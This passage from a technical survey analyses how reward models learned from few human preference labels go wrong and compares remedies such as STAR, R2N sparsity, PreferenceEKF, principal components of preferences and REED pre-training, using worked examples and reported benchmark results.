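because $\hat J(\pi^*)$ cannot exceed $\hat J(\hat\pi)$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao use the same decomposition in their proofs. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underrates the best policy, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If the step errors are at most $\delta$ on the behaviour of both policies, the loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Clips of the chosen policy can help reduce the second bracket, but they may say little about the first.

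Even a small scoring error can misdirect an algorithm trained on fixed data. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a handful of states, in which the reward model scores one step 3 instead of the true 2. The recorded data contain this step and the step leading up to it, but only in different episodes. An algorithm that maximises estimated value joins the two and chooses a path that no recorded episode followed. An algorithm that selects among whole recorded episodes cannot choose this path, but it also cannot find a good path that combines parts of two episodes.

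In online training, reward errors also affect the Q-network, which estimates the value of each action. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why PEBBLE's performance drops when preference training begins. The newly reset Q-network learns from an inaccurate reward model and gives the policy a poor learning signal, which erases what the policy had gained from exploring. The policy loses the varied behaviour that the next queries depend on.

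Q-networks can also overestimate values on their own. The estimate for one action includes the estimated value of the next action, which the policy picks because its estimate is high, so overestimates are more likely to feed into earlier estimates. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in both the reward model and the Q-network. To limit the reward gap, it replaces each decisive label with a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the winner, so that the loss is smallest at a gap of $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. It also trains a second, conservative Q-network that uses only actions from stored experience, and penalises the policy for moving away from the actions this network scores highly.

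They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per task. The label limits were 100 for Cheetah and two of the robot-arm tasks, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The scores below are relative to training on the true reward.

| Method | Walking and running robots | Robot arms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
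| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| MRN, the best earlier method tested | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

This is strong evidence that limiting overestimation helps when labels are scarce. The first component alone may do little against wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues tested a formula equivalent to $\varepsilon=0.05$ with 30% of the labels wrong, and the return on Walker was 425, compared with 431 for plain PEBBLE. The second component reduces overestimation by keeping the policy near actions it has already tried, so it doesn't help find good behaviours that the model underrates.

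### Errors next to the current policy

A policy usually changes in small steps, so its next change depends mainly on how the reward model scores slightly different behaviour. Errors in the model's other scores may not matter yet. In the two-feature example, the equal weights on distance and knee height push the policy in a direction 45 degrees away from the right one. Each unit of change gains 0.71 units of true reward instead of 1, even if the model scores the current behaviour correctly.

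In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on a fixed set of labelled behaviour reliably assess trajectories similar to that behaviour but become unreliable on the unfamiliar ones that a policy produces while exploring. Errors on trajectories close to the current policy's do the most direct damage, because they misdirect its next updates. The team attributes these errors to the narrow coverage of the labelled behaviour, which earlier work on choosing better queries had neglected.

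Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration, extends exploration into regions near the current policy that the data cover too thinly. It also draws queries from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the model learns about new behaviour without becoming less accurate on the old. On continuous control tasks, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, the method made better use of both labels and practice than the algorithms they compared it with. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024), a workshop paper on the same algorithm, also concentrates the labels near the policy and reports that more diverse queries make the labels more useful.

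*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* identifies a similar problem in how queries are chosen. Queries chosen to improve the reward model as a whole may concern behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, in which case they contribute little to its next updates. The paper's simpler remedy is to pick clips at random from the most recent trajectories.

Using only recent clips has a drawback that a mixture avoids. If the robot has settled into knee-lifting, both clips in a recent pair show knee-lifting, perhaps with knee heights 0.2 apart. Their true rewards are equal, so either answer is equally likely and gives almost no information about the weight on knee height. Comparing the knee-lifting clip (0, 3) with the walking clip (1, 0) gives nearly 180 times as much information about that weight, provided that the weight on distance is known. That comparison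 requires a query that includes an older or deliberately different clip.

### When exploration corrects the error

A reasonable objection is that early errors are temporary, and that the policy's search for high scores is an efficient way to find them. On this view, a policy that pursues an overrated behaviour produces clips of it, the trainer marks the clips down, and the refitted model no longer overrates the behaviour.

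The two-feature example supports the objection. Suppose that, after the robot has learned to lift its knee, the next query compares a knee-lifting clip with a walking clip and the trainer prefers walking. Refitting the model to both labels with the same weight decay as before gives weights of (2.03, −0.26). Walking now scores 2.03 and knee-lifting −0.77, so one answer has reversed the ranking. But under the Bradley–Terry model there is a 27% chance that the trainer prefers the knee-lifting clip, in which case the weights become (0.73, 1.54) and the error grows. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start, which also suggests that later labels correct a good deal of the early error.

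The correction can only happen while labels are still being collected, so any behaviour the policy discovers after the last labelling session goes unlabelled. Most language-model pipelines train on a fixed set of comparisons, so nothing new that the policy discovers during training is labelled.

The queries also have to include the new behaviour, and a large store of old experience makes this less likely. By the tenth round, the newest twenty episodes are a tenth of everything the robot has done. If the program draws both clips at random from the whole store, only 18% of queries compare a new clip with an old one. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that *B-Pref* draws queries from a separate store, whose size can be set independently of the data used to train the policy. If that store holds only the latest 100 episodes, the share rises to 32%.

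Even when the queries reach the new behaviour, there may be too many errors to correct one at a time. In the earlier example with one good action worth 3σ, an average of 1.35 out of 1,000 worthless actions outscore it, and a few rounds would probably find and correct them. Out of a million worthless actions, about 1,350 do, and a policy that finds one per round would make almost no progress in ten rounds. In practice, a label on one action also changes the scores of similar actions, so a single correction may remove hundreds of these errors. Self-correction is therefore most plausible when the model's errors are strongly correlated, as in the two-feature example, or when the robot has few outputs.

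*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring examples with extreme rewards during training. This takes little effort and can catch overrated behaviour even after the label budget has run out, but it doesn't help with behaviour that the model underrates. An underrated stride would not appear among the highest-scoring clips, and if the robot has never taken such a stride, it would not appear in any clip.

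## Reducing the number of dimensions to be fitted

When there are too few labels for the number of unknowns, one remedy is to have fewer unknowns. A designer can reduce three different things:

- **Input features.** The reward model can read torso height and forward speed, for example, but not ankle torque.
- **Directions in a fixed embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers that an already trained network computes from each behaviour. A direction is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the reward model can use only some of the directions.
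- **Weights that are free to move.** The model can keep all its inputs and weights, but fitting can change the weights only along a few combinations.

All three assume that preferences depend on only a few dimensions. This is always true of a linear reward, because the score depends on a single direction, the weight vector $\theta$. But finding that direction in a space of 1,000 features is the original problem. Reducing the number of dimensions saves labels only if some other knowledge narrows down which directions to search.

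### A few relevant features

Sparsity is the assumption that only $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero, with no advance knowledge of which ones. Yao and colleagues prove that the best achievable squared error is then of order $k\log(d/k)/n$ instead of $d/n$. With $k=5$ and $d=1{,}000$, reaching an error of 0.2 takes about 130 labels instead of 5,000, ignoring constants. Another 1,000 irrelevant features would add only 17 labels.

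The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of features. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes 43 bits. A label carries at most one bit, so no method can reliably find the set with fewer than 43 labels.

Fitting the model to every possible set and keeping the best one achieves the optimal rate, but 8 trillion fits are impractical. The usual substitute is the $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the average loss:

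$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{loss}(\theta)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^d|\theta_j|$$

Ordinary weight decay pulls less on a weight as it approaches zero, so many small weights remain nonzero. The $\ell_1$ penalty pulls with constant strength $\beta$, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless the slope of the loss exceeds $\beta$. The method doesn't require knowing $k$. In theory, $\beta$ should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the best values found by search for 10 to 100,000 labels roughly followed this rule.

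The features determine how close the penalty comes to the optimal rate. Without any condition on them, Yao and colleagues prove an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, so the example needs about 860 labels. Under a *restricted eigenvalue condition*, the error is of order $k\log d/n$, and the example needs about 170. This condition requires that any change to the weights concentrated on at most $k$ features noticeably alter the predicted reward gaps on the labelled queries.

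The two-feature Walker model with its single (1, 1) label violates this condition, because adding (1, −1) to the weights does not change the predicted gap. With $\beta=0.1$, the fitted weights add up to 2.20, but the penalty is the same for (2.20, 0), (0, 2.20) and every point between them. If the clips had differed by (1, 1.1), the $\ell_1$ penalty would have put all the weight on knee height, because each unit of weight there produces a slightly larger gap. Weight decay would have split the weight almost equally. The $\ell_1$ penalty can therefore drop a relevant feature and keep an irrelevant one when the two rise together.

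The restricted eigenvalue condition is hard to verify. A stricter condition that guarantees the faster rate is easier to check. For $k=5$ and features scaled to unit variance, it limits the correlation between any two features to 1/160. Even independent features have chance correlations of about $1/\sqrt n$ in a sample of $n$ labels, so a typical pair would need more than 25,000 labels to meet the limit.

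The constants are also large. With the values the paper gives for the Bradley–Terry model when reward gaps are at most 1, the faster bound guarantees an error of 0.2 only after about 1.3 million labels. The theory therefore explains why irrelevant features need not greatly increase the number of labels required, but it can't be used to decide how many labels to collect.

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated preferences over 100 independent features, which is the easiest case for it. The penalty gave a lower error than maximum likelihood when few features mattered, and the advantage was largest with few labels.

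They then applied the penalty to the last layer of language-model reward models while training every layer. The table shows test accuracy on two public preference datasets.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, $\ell_1$ | SHP, no penalty | SHP, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

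The gains are about one percentage point and somewhat overstated, because each is the best result from 13 penalty strengths. These tests also had plenty of data, since rm-static contains 76,300 comparisons.

Yao and colleagues' test is more informative because it used fewer labels. They froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of the last layer, setting the penalty strength with a formula instead of a search. Accuracy improved by at least 3%. On rm-static, the fitted model used about 90 features (4.5%) with 800 labels and about 150 (7.5%) with 3,200. The count may have risen because the penalty weakens as labels are added, which lets in irrelevant features. Or many features may each matter a little, in which case the preferences are only approximately sparse.

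### Dropping and regrowing connections

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) applies sparsity to neural-network reward models trained online. Its method, R2N (robust to noise), limits the connections between the inputs and the first hidden layer.

1. Before training, the program removes 80% of these connections at random. The first layer has 128 units, so each input keeps about 26 connections.
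2. After every 100 updates of the reward model, it drops the fifth of the remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero.
3. It calculates the gradient of the loss for every missing connection and adds back as many as it dropped, choosing those with the largest gradients.

The program also applies this procedure to the policy and the Q-network. A connection to a relevant input tends to get a consistent gradient, while the gradients for a noise input mostly cancel out over many labels. By the end of training, the relevant inputs had more connections on average than the noise inputs.

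With few labels, the gradients for noise inputs do not reliably cancel out. On Walker, the tests added 217 noise inputs to the 24 real ones, and each round supplied 40 labels. After the first round, at least one noise input would typically correlate above 0.4 with the trainer's answers by chance. After all 4,000 labels, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.05. The program can correct an early mistake in selecting inputs by later dropping the connection to noise.

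The main tests used a scripted teacher and noise drawn independently at every step. The table gives true returns, averaged over 14 runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | Real inputs / all inputs | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 / 51 | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Cheetah | 17 / 171 | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Walker | 24 / 241 | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Quadruped | 68 / 260 | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
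| Humanoid (standing) | 67 / 224 | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

R2N also improved two extensions of PEBBLE on all five tasks. But further experiments on Cheetah show that these gains come mostly from better policy training. A shortage of labels was evidently not the main obstacle. When 90% of the inputs were noise, raising the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 increased PEBBLE's return only from 176 to 277, and R2N's from 373 to 416. Without the noise inputs, PEBBLE reached 765 with 1,000 labels.

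Applying the method to only one part of the system supports this explanation. With 1,000 labels and five runs per version, the returns were:

| Where connections are dropped and regrown | Return on Cheetah |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (PEBBLE) | 238 |
| Reward model only | 265 |
| Policy and Q-network only | 327 |
| All three | 385 |

The gain from changing only the reward model is within the variation between runs. But changing it together with the policy and Q-network brought a further significant gain, so a sparser reward model probably helps once the policy can use it.

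It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from finding the relevant inputs. Muslimani and colleagues compared R2N with a version that removes 80% of the connections at random and keeps the selection fixed. On Cheetah, the fixed version reached a final return of 377, against 385 for R2N, and on Cartpole it did slightly better than R2N. The final returns differed significantly only on Humanoid, where R2N reached 155 and the fixed version 81. A random selection cannot favour relevant inputs, so much of the improvement on the other tasks may come from having fewer connections.

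Sparsity lowers performance if every input is relevant. On Cheetah without noise inputs, R2N's return was 710, compared with PEBBLE's 765. Sparsity also helps less when noise looks like real data. In one test, each noise input took its values from the distribution of a real input. With 4,000 labels, R2N's return on Cheetah fell from 434 to 220, still well above PEBBLE's 94, but on Walker it no longer outperformed PEBBLE.

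Unlike many real distractions, even these imitations had no connection to what the robot was doing. A real distraction such as joint speed in the Reacher experiment of Tien and colleagues has a consistent gradient, so R2N would probably keep it.

### Moving the weights along 200 directions

PreferenceEKF, the method of Zhou and Biyik, keeps all the inputs and restricts how the weights can change. The full weight vector $\theta$ depends on a much shorter vector $z$:

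$$\theta = Az+\theta_*$$

The matrix $A$ and the starting point $\theta_*$ stay fixed, so the labels determine only $z$. In the main experiments, $z$ has 200 entries and the reward model has two 64-unit layers. With 17 inputs, such a model has about 5,400 weights.

To obtain $A$, the standard version of the program trains the full network on eight labelled pairs for 420 gradient steps and saves the weights at 200 of these steps. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the saved weights vary most, and these directions become the columns of $A$. The weights at the last step become $\theta_*$. Alternatively, the program can fill $A$ with random numbers, which requires no labels.

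The program then uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here $z$ is the hidden quantity and each label is a measurement. The filter represents its estimate of $z$ with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $P$, which records the uncertainty. For each new label $y$ (1 if the trainer prefers the first clip, otherwise 0), it performs three steps.

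1. It adds a little uncertainty to $P$, so that the model can continue to change.
2. It calculates the predicted probability $\hat p$ that the trainer prefers the first clip, and the gradient $H$ of this probability with respect to $z$.
3. It updates the mean and the covariance:

$$K=\frac{PH^\top}{HPH^\top+V},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+K(y-\hat p),\qquad P\leftarrow P-KHP$$

$V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the label. The larger $P$ is relative to $V$, the further the label moves the mean. Working with $z$ makes this practical, since $P$ has 40,000 entries for 200 dimensions but would have about 29 million for the full network.

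Suppose both weights in the two-feature model start at 0 with a variance of 0.07, and $V$ is also 0.07, as in the paper. After the trainer prefers the clip with the (1, 1) advantage, both weights rise to 0.11. The variance of their sum falls from 0.140 to 0.124, but the variance of their difference remains 0.140. The filter's covariance therefore shows that the label gave no information about how to divide the credit between distance and knee height.

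The gradient $H$ contains the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is nearly zero for a confident prediction. If the model predicts a gap of 5 and the trainer chooses the other clip, the label moves the weights only about 1/19 as far as a label on an evenly matched pair. This limits the effect of labeling mistakes on easy queries, which is large in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, but it also makes the filter slow to correct its own confident mistakes.

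#### Results with 60 queries

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, covering walking and running robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each run started with eight labels and added 60 queries, answered by a scripted teacher that was wrong 5–15% of the time. They compared the method with four other ways to represent uncertainty in a neural network: an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random weights), the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around the fitted weights), and a sampler that varies only the last layer.

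PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels better over the course of training than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. It did about as well as the last-layer sampler (p = 0.064), but took 12 minutes compared with the sampler's 780. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF, mainly because it retrains on all earlier labels after each new one.

In a separate test with three runs and five networks per method, PreferenceEKF gave the actual answers a geometric mean probability of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble. With 100 networks each, the gap was much smaller, with PreferenceEKF at 0.77 and the ensemble at 0.73.

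There is less evidence on calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, when it predicts an 80% chance that the trainer will prefer the first clip, the trainer should do so in 80% of cases. In three runs on one dataset, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest mean squared error in its predicted probabilities, behind the ensemble.

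Having few dimensions probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. With 200 dimensions and 68 labels, $d/n$ is 2.9, so the labels alone still cannot determine $z$, and the estimate depends heavily on the filter's initial assumption that $z$ is small. In a test of different subspace sizes on one dataset, singular value decomposition did better than random directions for small subspaces, but random directions matched or beat it as the number of dimensions grew.

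The settings for the three kinds of noise also matter. With a large initial variance and a small $V$, accuracy on held-out queries rose for a few labels and then steadily declined. With the opposite settings, the model hardly learned. Zhou and Biyik chose the values by a search, which is difficult to repeat with only 60 labels from a person.

#### Three rules for choosing queries

Since the filter can generate many plausible reward models from $\mu$ and $P$, Zhou and Biyik also used it to compare rules for choosing the next query. *Entropy* picks the pair for which the average prediction is closest to 50%. *Disagreement* picks the pair on which the sampled models differ most about the winner. *Information gain* picks the pair with the highest

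$$H(y)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta)\big]$$

where $H$ now stands for entropy in bits. The first term measures uncertainty about the answer, and the second subtracts the part that would remain even if the reward model were known. If two sampled models both predict 50%, the entropy is one bit but the gain is zero, because the clips are equally good under both. If the models predict 90% and 10%, the entropy is again one bit, but the gain is 0.53 bits.

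Information gain was the best rule for choosing queries overall, but its benefit depended on the method. It clearly beat random queries for the ensemble, and by smaller margins for the Laplace approximation and the last-layer sampler. The improvement for PreferenceEKF was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and dropout did not improve. With entropy or disagreement, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries, and disagreement did much worse on two of the 12 datasets. Most of PreferenceEKF's advantage with few labels therefore comes from how it fits the reward, not from how it chooses queries.

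#### Similar policies and a poor fit to crowd labels

The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the recorded data with each learned reward, all the methods produced about equally good policies. Most matched policies trained on the true reward or came slightly below them. This is reassuring about learning from few labels, but it gives no reason to prefer one method. A policy trained on fixed recordings also has less chance to find behaviour that the learned reward overrates than one trained in the online loop.

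None of the methods predicted human labels well when the labels came from a crowd, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. But the ensemble and the last-layer sampler aren't limited to one peak, and they failed too. A simpler explanation is that no single reward function fits people who disagree, however the method represents its uncertainty.

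### Principal components of preferences

For language models, an embedding with thousands of numbers is already available. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of useful directions in it. For each of 550,000 labelled pairs, they subtract the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward model.

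Some of the directions match recognisable qualities. The table compares the best of the first 100 directions with a single reward fitted to the same embedding, which comes from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model.

| Quality tested | Single reward | Best direction | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 1st |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33rd |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th |
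| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 13th |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 35th |

The differences are partly due to selection. The subsets for the last four rows can be as small as about 80 examples, and the best of 100 directions with chance-level accuracy would score about 64% on a subset that size. The scores for humour and user-friendliness are far above that.

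The mathematical argument for the method does not hold up, however. The paper centres the differences so that their average is zero, and then approximates the Bradley–Terry gradient by a straight line. With covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a weight penalty $\lambda$, the best weights satisfy

$$\Sigma w=\frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w$$

which looks like the equation for a principal component. But the slope $c$ of the line is −1/4, so the equation requires a negative eigenvalue, and a covariance matrix has none. The only solution is $w=0$.

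Centring the differences between preferred and rejected answers removes their average, which is the part that depends on the labels. Swapping winner and loser turns a difference $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. The principal components therefore describe how answers differ, whether or not people care about those differences. The first component probably predicts preferences well because the embedding comes from an existing reward model already trained on preference labels.

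For a new user, Luo and colleagues combine the directions with weights based on a small set of that user's labels:

$$k_i=\frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss of direction $i$ on these labels. They report that the combination predicts preferences better than a single reward and than earlier methods that reweight an ensemble.

The formula needs few labels because it keeps the weights within a narrow range. If the score gaps from every direction have a standard deviation of 1, a direction that orders every pair correctly gets about 1.5 times the weight of one that orders them at random. Ten labels are enough to estimate the weight of a direction that orders pairs at random to within about a sixth. More labels make the weights more precise but do not increase the ratio, because $L_i$ is an average, not a sum.

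Ordinary logistic regression on the chosen directions would allow larger differences. By the $d/n$ rule, fitting 40 directions to an error of 0.2 takes 200 labels, while fitting all 4,096 directions of an embedding from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 20,480. Keeping only the first 30 directions would reduce the number of labels to 150. But the best direction for linguistic creativity in that embedding was the 38th, so this would remove it even for a user who cares mainly about creativity.

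### The cost of a wrong reduction

Suppose a linear reward has 30 independent features and a typical gap of 1, and a designer fits it along only five directions chosen in advance. With $n$ labels and answers close to evenly split, random variation adds about $4\times30/n$ to the squared error of the full model and $4\times5/n$ to that of the reduced one. The reduced model also has a systematic error, equal to the share of the true reward that the five directions miss. The table shows how many labels the full model needs to match the reduced model's error, and how many pairs the reduced model would still misorder with unlimited labels if the features are Gaussian.

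| Share of squared gap discarded | Reduced model has lower squared error up to | Pairs misordered with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 labels | 3% |
| 10% | 1,000 labels | 10% |
| 50% | 200 labels | 25% |
| 100% | 100 labels | 50% |

A reduction that loses a tenth of the reward is therefore worthwhile for the numbers of labels common in robot control. The last row shows that squared error can be a misleading way to judge a reduction. With up to about 100 labels, a model fitted on five useless directions has a lower squared error than the full model, although it orders pairs no better than chance. The full model's predictions vary so much with this few labels that always predicting no gap gives a smaller error.

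The methods differ in how easily they can lose important information. The $\ell_1$ penalty and R2N keep every feature available, so later labels can bring back one that was missing at first. But they search only among the given features. A preference for smooth movement may involve all six of Walker's torques, and then few features can be dropped even though the reward is simple to describe.

Principal components are riskier if the designer computes them from early robot behaviour. Walker's first clips contain plenty of uncontrolled limb movement but hardly any forward travel, so the leading components would describe the limbs. Forward speed would be among the last components and would probably be discarded. The reward model then could not represent a preference for faster clips, however many labels the trainer gave.

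PreferenceEKF's standard version has a similar weakness, since the directions in $A$ come from training on eight labels. In a linear model, every gradient step is a combination of the eight feature differences, so the saved weights would span at most nine directions, including the starting point. A neural network's gradients change as its weights change, so its saved weights can vary more. When Zhou and Biyik replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the resulting directions worked poorly, probably because the saved weights varied less.

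Random directions don't depend on early labels, but they would be a bad choice for a linear reward. A random 200-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space contains on average a fifth of the squared length of the true weight vector. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the best model in that subspace would misorder 35% of pairs even with unlimited labels. Neural networks probably don't have this problem, because many different weight settings produce nearly the same scores, so a random subspace is likely to pass close to a good one. Zhou and Biyik still warn that reducing the dimensions could lose information, amplify biases or neglect minority preferences.

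Other methods could adapt R2N's regrowth step as a check. After fitting the reduced model, a program can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each discarded feature or direction. If restoring one would lower the loss consistently across the labels, the reduction has probably removed something the trainer cares about. The check needs no extra labels, but it can detect only features that vary in the labelled clips. If the robot has not yet moved forward in any clip, the gradient for forward speed is zero whether or not the trainer wants it to walk.

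## Learning a representation before the labels arrive

On Walker, a run with 50 labels has stored about 200,000 time steps by its last labelling session, and the labelled clips cover at most 5,000 of them. The remaining steps show only how the robot moves, not what the trainer wants. A program can use them to learn a set of features, called a *representation*, and use the labels only to relate those features to reward.

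The representation affects how a reward model generalises from its labels. In the two-feature example, a single label for the clip with more distance and more knee height gave both features equal weight, so the knee-lifting clip outscored the walking clip. Suppose a representation triples the scale of distance. The difference between the labelled clips becomes (3, 1), and weight decay splits the weight in the same proportion. Because the distance values are also tripled, each original unit of distance now adds nine times as much to the score as a unit of knee height. With the same label, the walking clip now outscores the knee-lifting clip by three to one. If the representation had tripled knee height instead, the knee-lifting clip would outscore the walking clip by 27 to one.

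Pre-training can therefore correct an early reward model or make it worse, depending on whether the features that stand out in the unlabelled data are the ones the trainer cares about.

### Predicting the next state

The usual reward model scores each state and action separately, without information about what the action leads to. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) argue that people probably judge outcomes instead. Before each labelling session, their method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what happens next.

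1. The program draws stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a single embedding.
3. A linear layer predicts the next state's embedding from the combined one. This layer is deliberately simple, so the combined embedding has to contain most of the information about the robot's dynamics.
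4. The program compares the prediction with the actual next state's embedding and adjusts the networks to reduce the error.
5. It copies the encoding networks into the reward model, where another linear layer turns the combined embedding into a score.
6. The trainer answers the new queries, and the program fits the reward model to the labels.

The comparison in step 4 has two versions. The *distillation* version maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings. The *contrastive* version requires the prediction to be closer to the true next state than to other states in the same batch.

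On Walker, the last layer of the reward model has 256 weights, about five per label when there are 50 labels, and fitting to the labels also adjusts the layers below it. REED therefore still leaves more unknowns than labels, which a designer might avoid by selecting a few features. Its benefit must come from placing behaviours with similar consequences close together, so that a label on one also changes the scores of the others.

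#### Results with 50 labels

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested REED more widely. The table compares PEBBLE with and without REED, using an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs per setting. Each value is the policy's true return divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the policy learns and how well it performs at the end.

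| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With REED, distillation | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the paper's main result, REED reaches 83% of true-reward performance on Quadruped and 66% on Walker with 50 labels, compared with 38% and 21% for PEBBLE. The 83% and 66% come from different versions of REED, but either version gives a large improvement on both tasks. The paper also claims that REED needs only a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE. This holds on Quadruped, where REED with 50 labels beats PEBBLE with 500, but on Walker and Cheetah it comes close without matching PEBBLE.

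The advantage is clearest when the robot's state is given as camera images, which have far more input dimensions. On Walker, PEBBLE reached 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.11 with 1,000, while Contrastive REED reached 0.28 and 0.61. Metcalf and colleagues also tried pre-training the network to give an image and a slightly altered copy of it similar embeddings. This reached 0.46 with 1,000 labels but only 0.06 with 50, the same as PEBBLE. At least on this task, learning general visual features was not enough when labels were very scarce, but learning about movement helped.

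#### Where the gains shrink

Robot-arm tasks benefit less, and part of their benefit may come from a change in network architecture rather than from the prediction task. REED encodes states and actions in separate networks, whereas PEBBLE feeds them into one. Metcalf and colleagues tested this change without the prediction task and concluded that it does not meaningfully affect performance. Their results support that conclusion on Walker but not on the robot arms.

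| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Separate encoders only | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On the two arm tasks, separate encoders alone did at least as well as the full method, so learning to predict the next state may not have helped there.

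The distillation version often failed completely on these tasks. Most of a robot arm's state stays the same from one moment to the next, and the average cosine similarity between stored states was 0.9. An encoder can then do well on the training task by giving every state the same embedding, because identical embeddings have the highest possible cosine similarity. This is called *representation collapse*, and it leaves the reward model unable to tell states apart. The contrastive version is more robust because its encoder has to distinguish the true next state from other states, which is impossible if all the embeddings are the same.

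REED also depends on varied experience. The updated version of the 2017 method learns more slowly than PEBBLE and stores less varied behaviour. On Walker with 200 labels, adding REED to this updated version lowered its score from 0.93 to about 0.8.

Wrong labels can also remove much of the benefit. When one in ten of the 50 labels on Quadruped was reversed, contrastive REED raised PEBBLE's score only from 0.40 to 0.49. On Walker, it still raised the score from 0.22 to 0.44 at the same error rate. The paper describes the benefits as especially pronounced when labels are wrong, but the Quadruped results suggest the opposite. A better representation generalises further from each label, presumably including the wrong ones.

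#### Steadier scores

Each time the program refits the reward model, the scores of old behaviour change, and the policy and Q-network have to adapt. Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition varied across these updates on Walker and Quadruped. The scores varied less with REED than without it when there were few labels, but there was little difference with 500 or more labels. They think the steadier scores partly explain the better policies.

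Steady scores can still be wrong, since a collapsed encoder would give every transition the same score after every update. A second experiment tests the quality of the reward more directly by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. Policies trained this way on REED's rewards did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, and on Quadruped with more than 200 labels they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On Walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the ones trained alongside the reward model, which suggests that the model had overfitted to the behaviour it had seen.

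REED can only learn the dynamics of behaviour that appears in its stored transitions. If Walker has never taken a stride, those transitions don't show what a stride leads to, so REED's embedding of a stride is an extrapolation. Exploring before the first query reduces this problem, but random exploration is unlikely to produce a coordinated gait.

### Labelling poor behaviour in advance

Some judgements about unlabelled behaviour seem safe to make without a trainer. For example, a robot that moves at random is almost certainly not walking. Muslimani and Taylor's (2025) *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* uses such judgements in a method called sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP).

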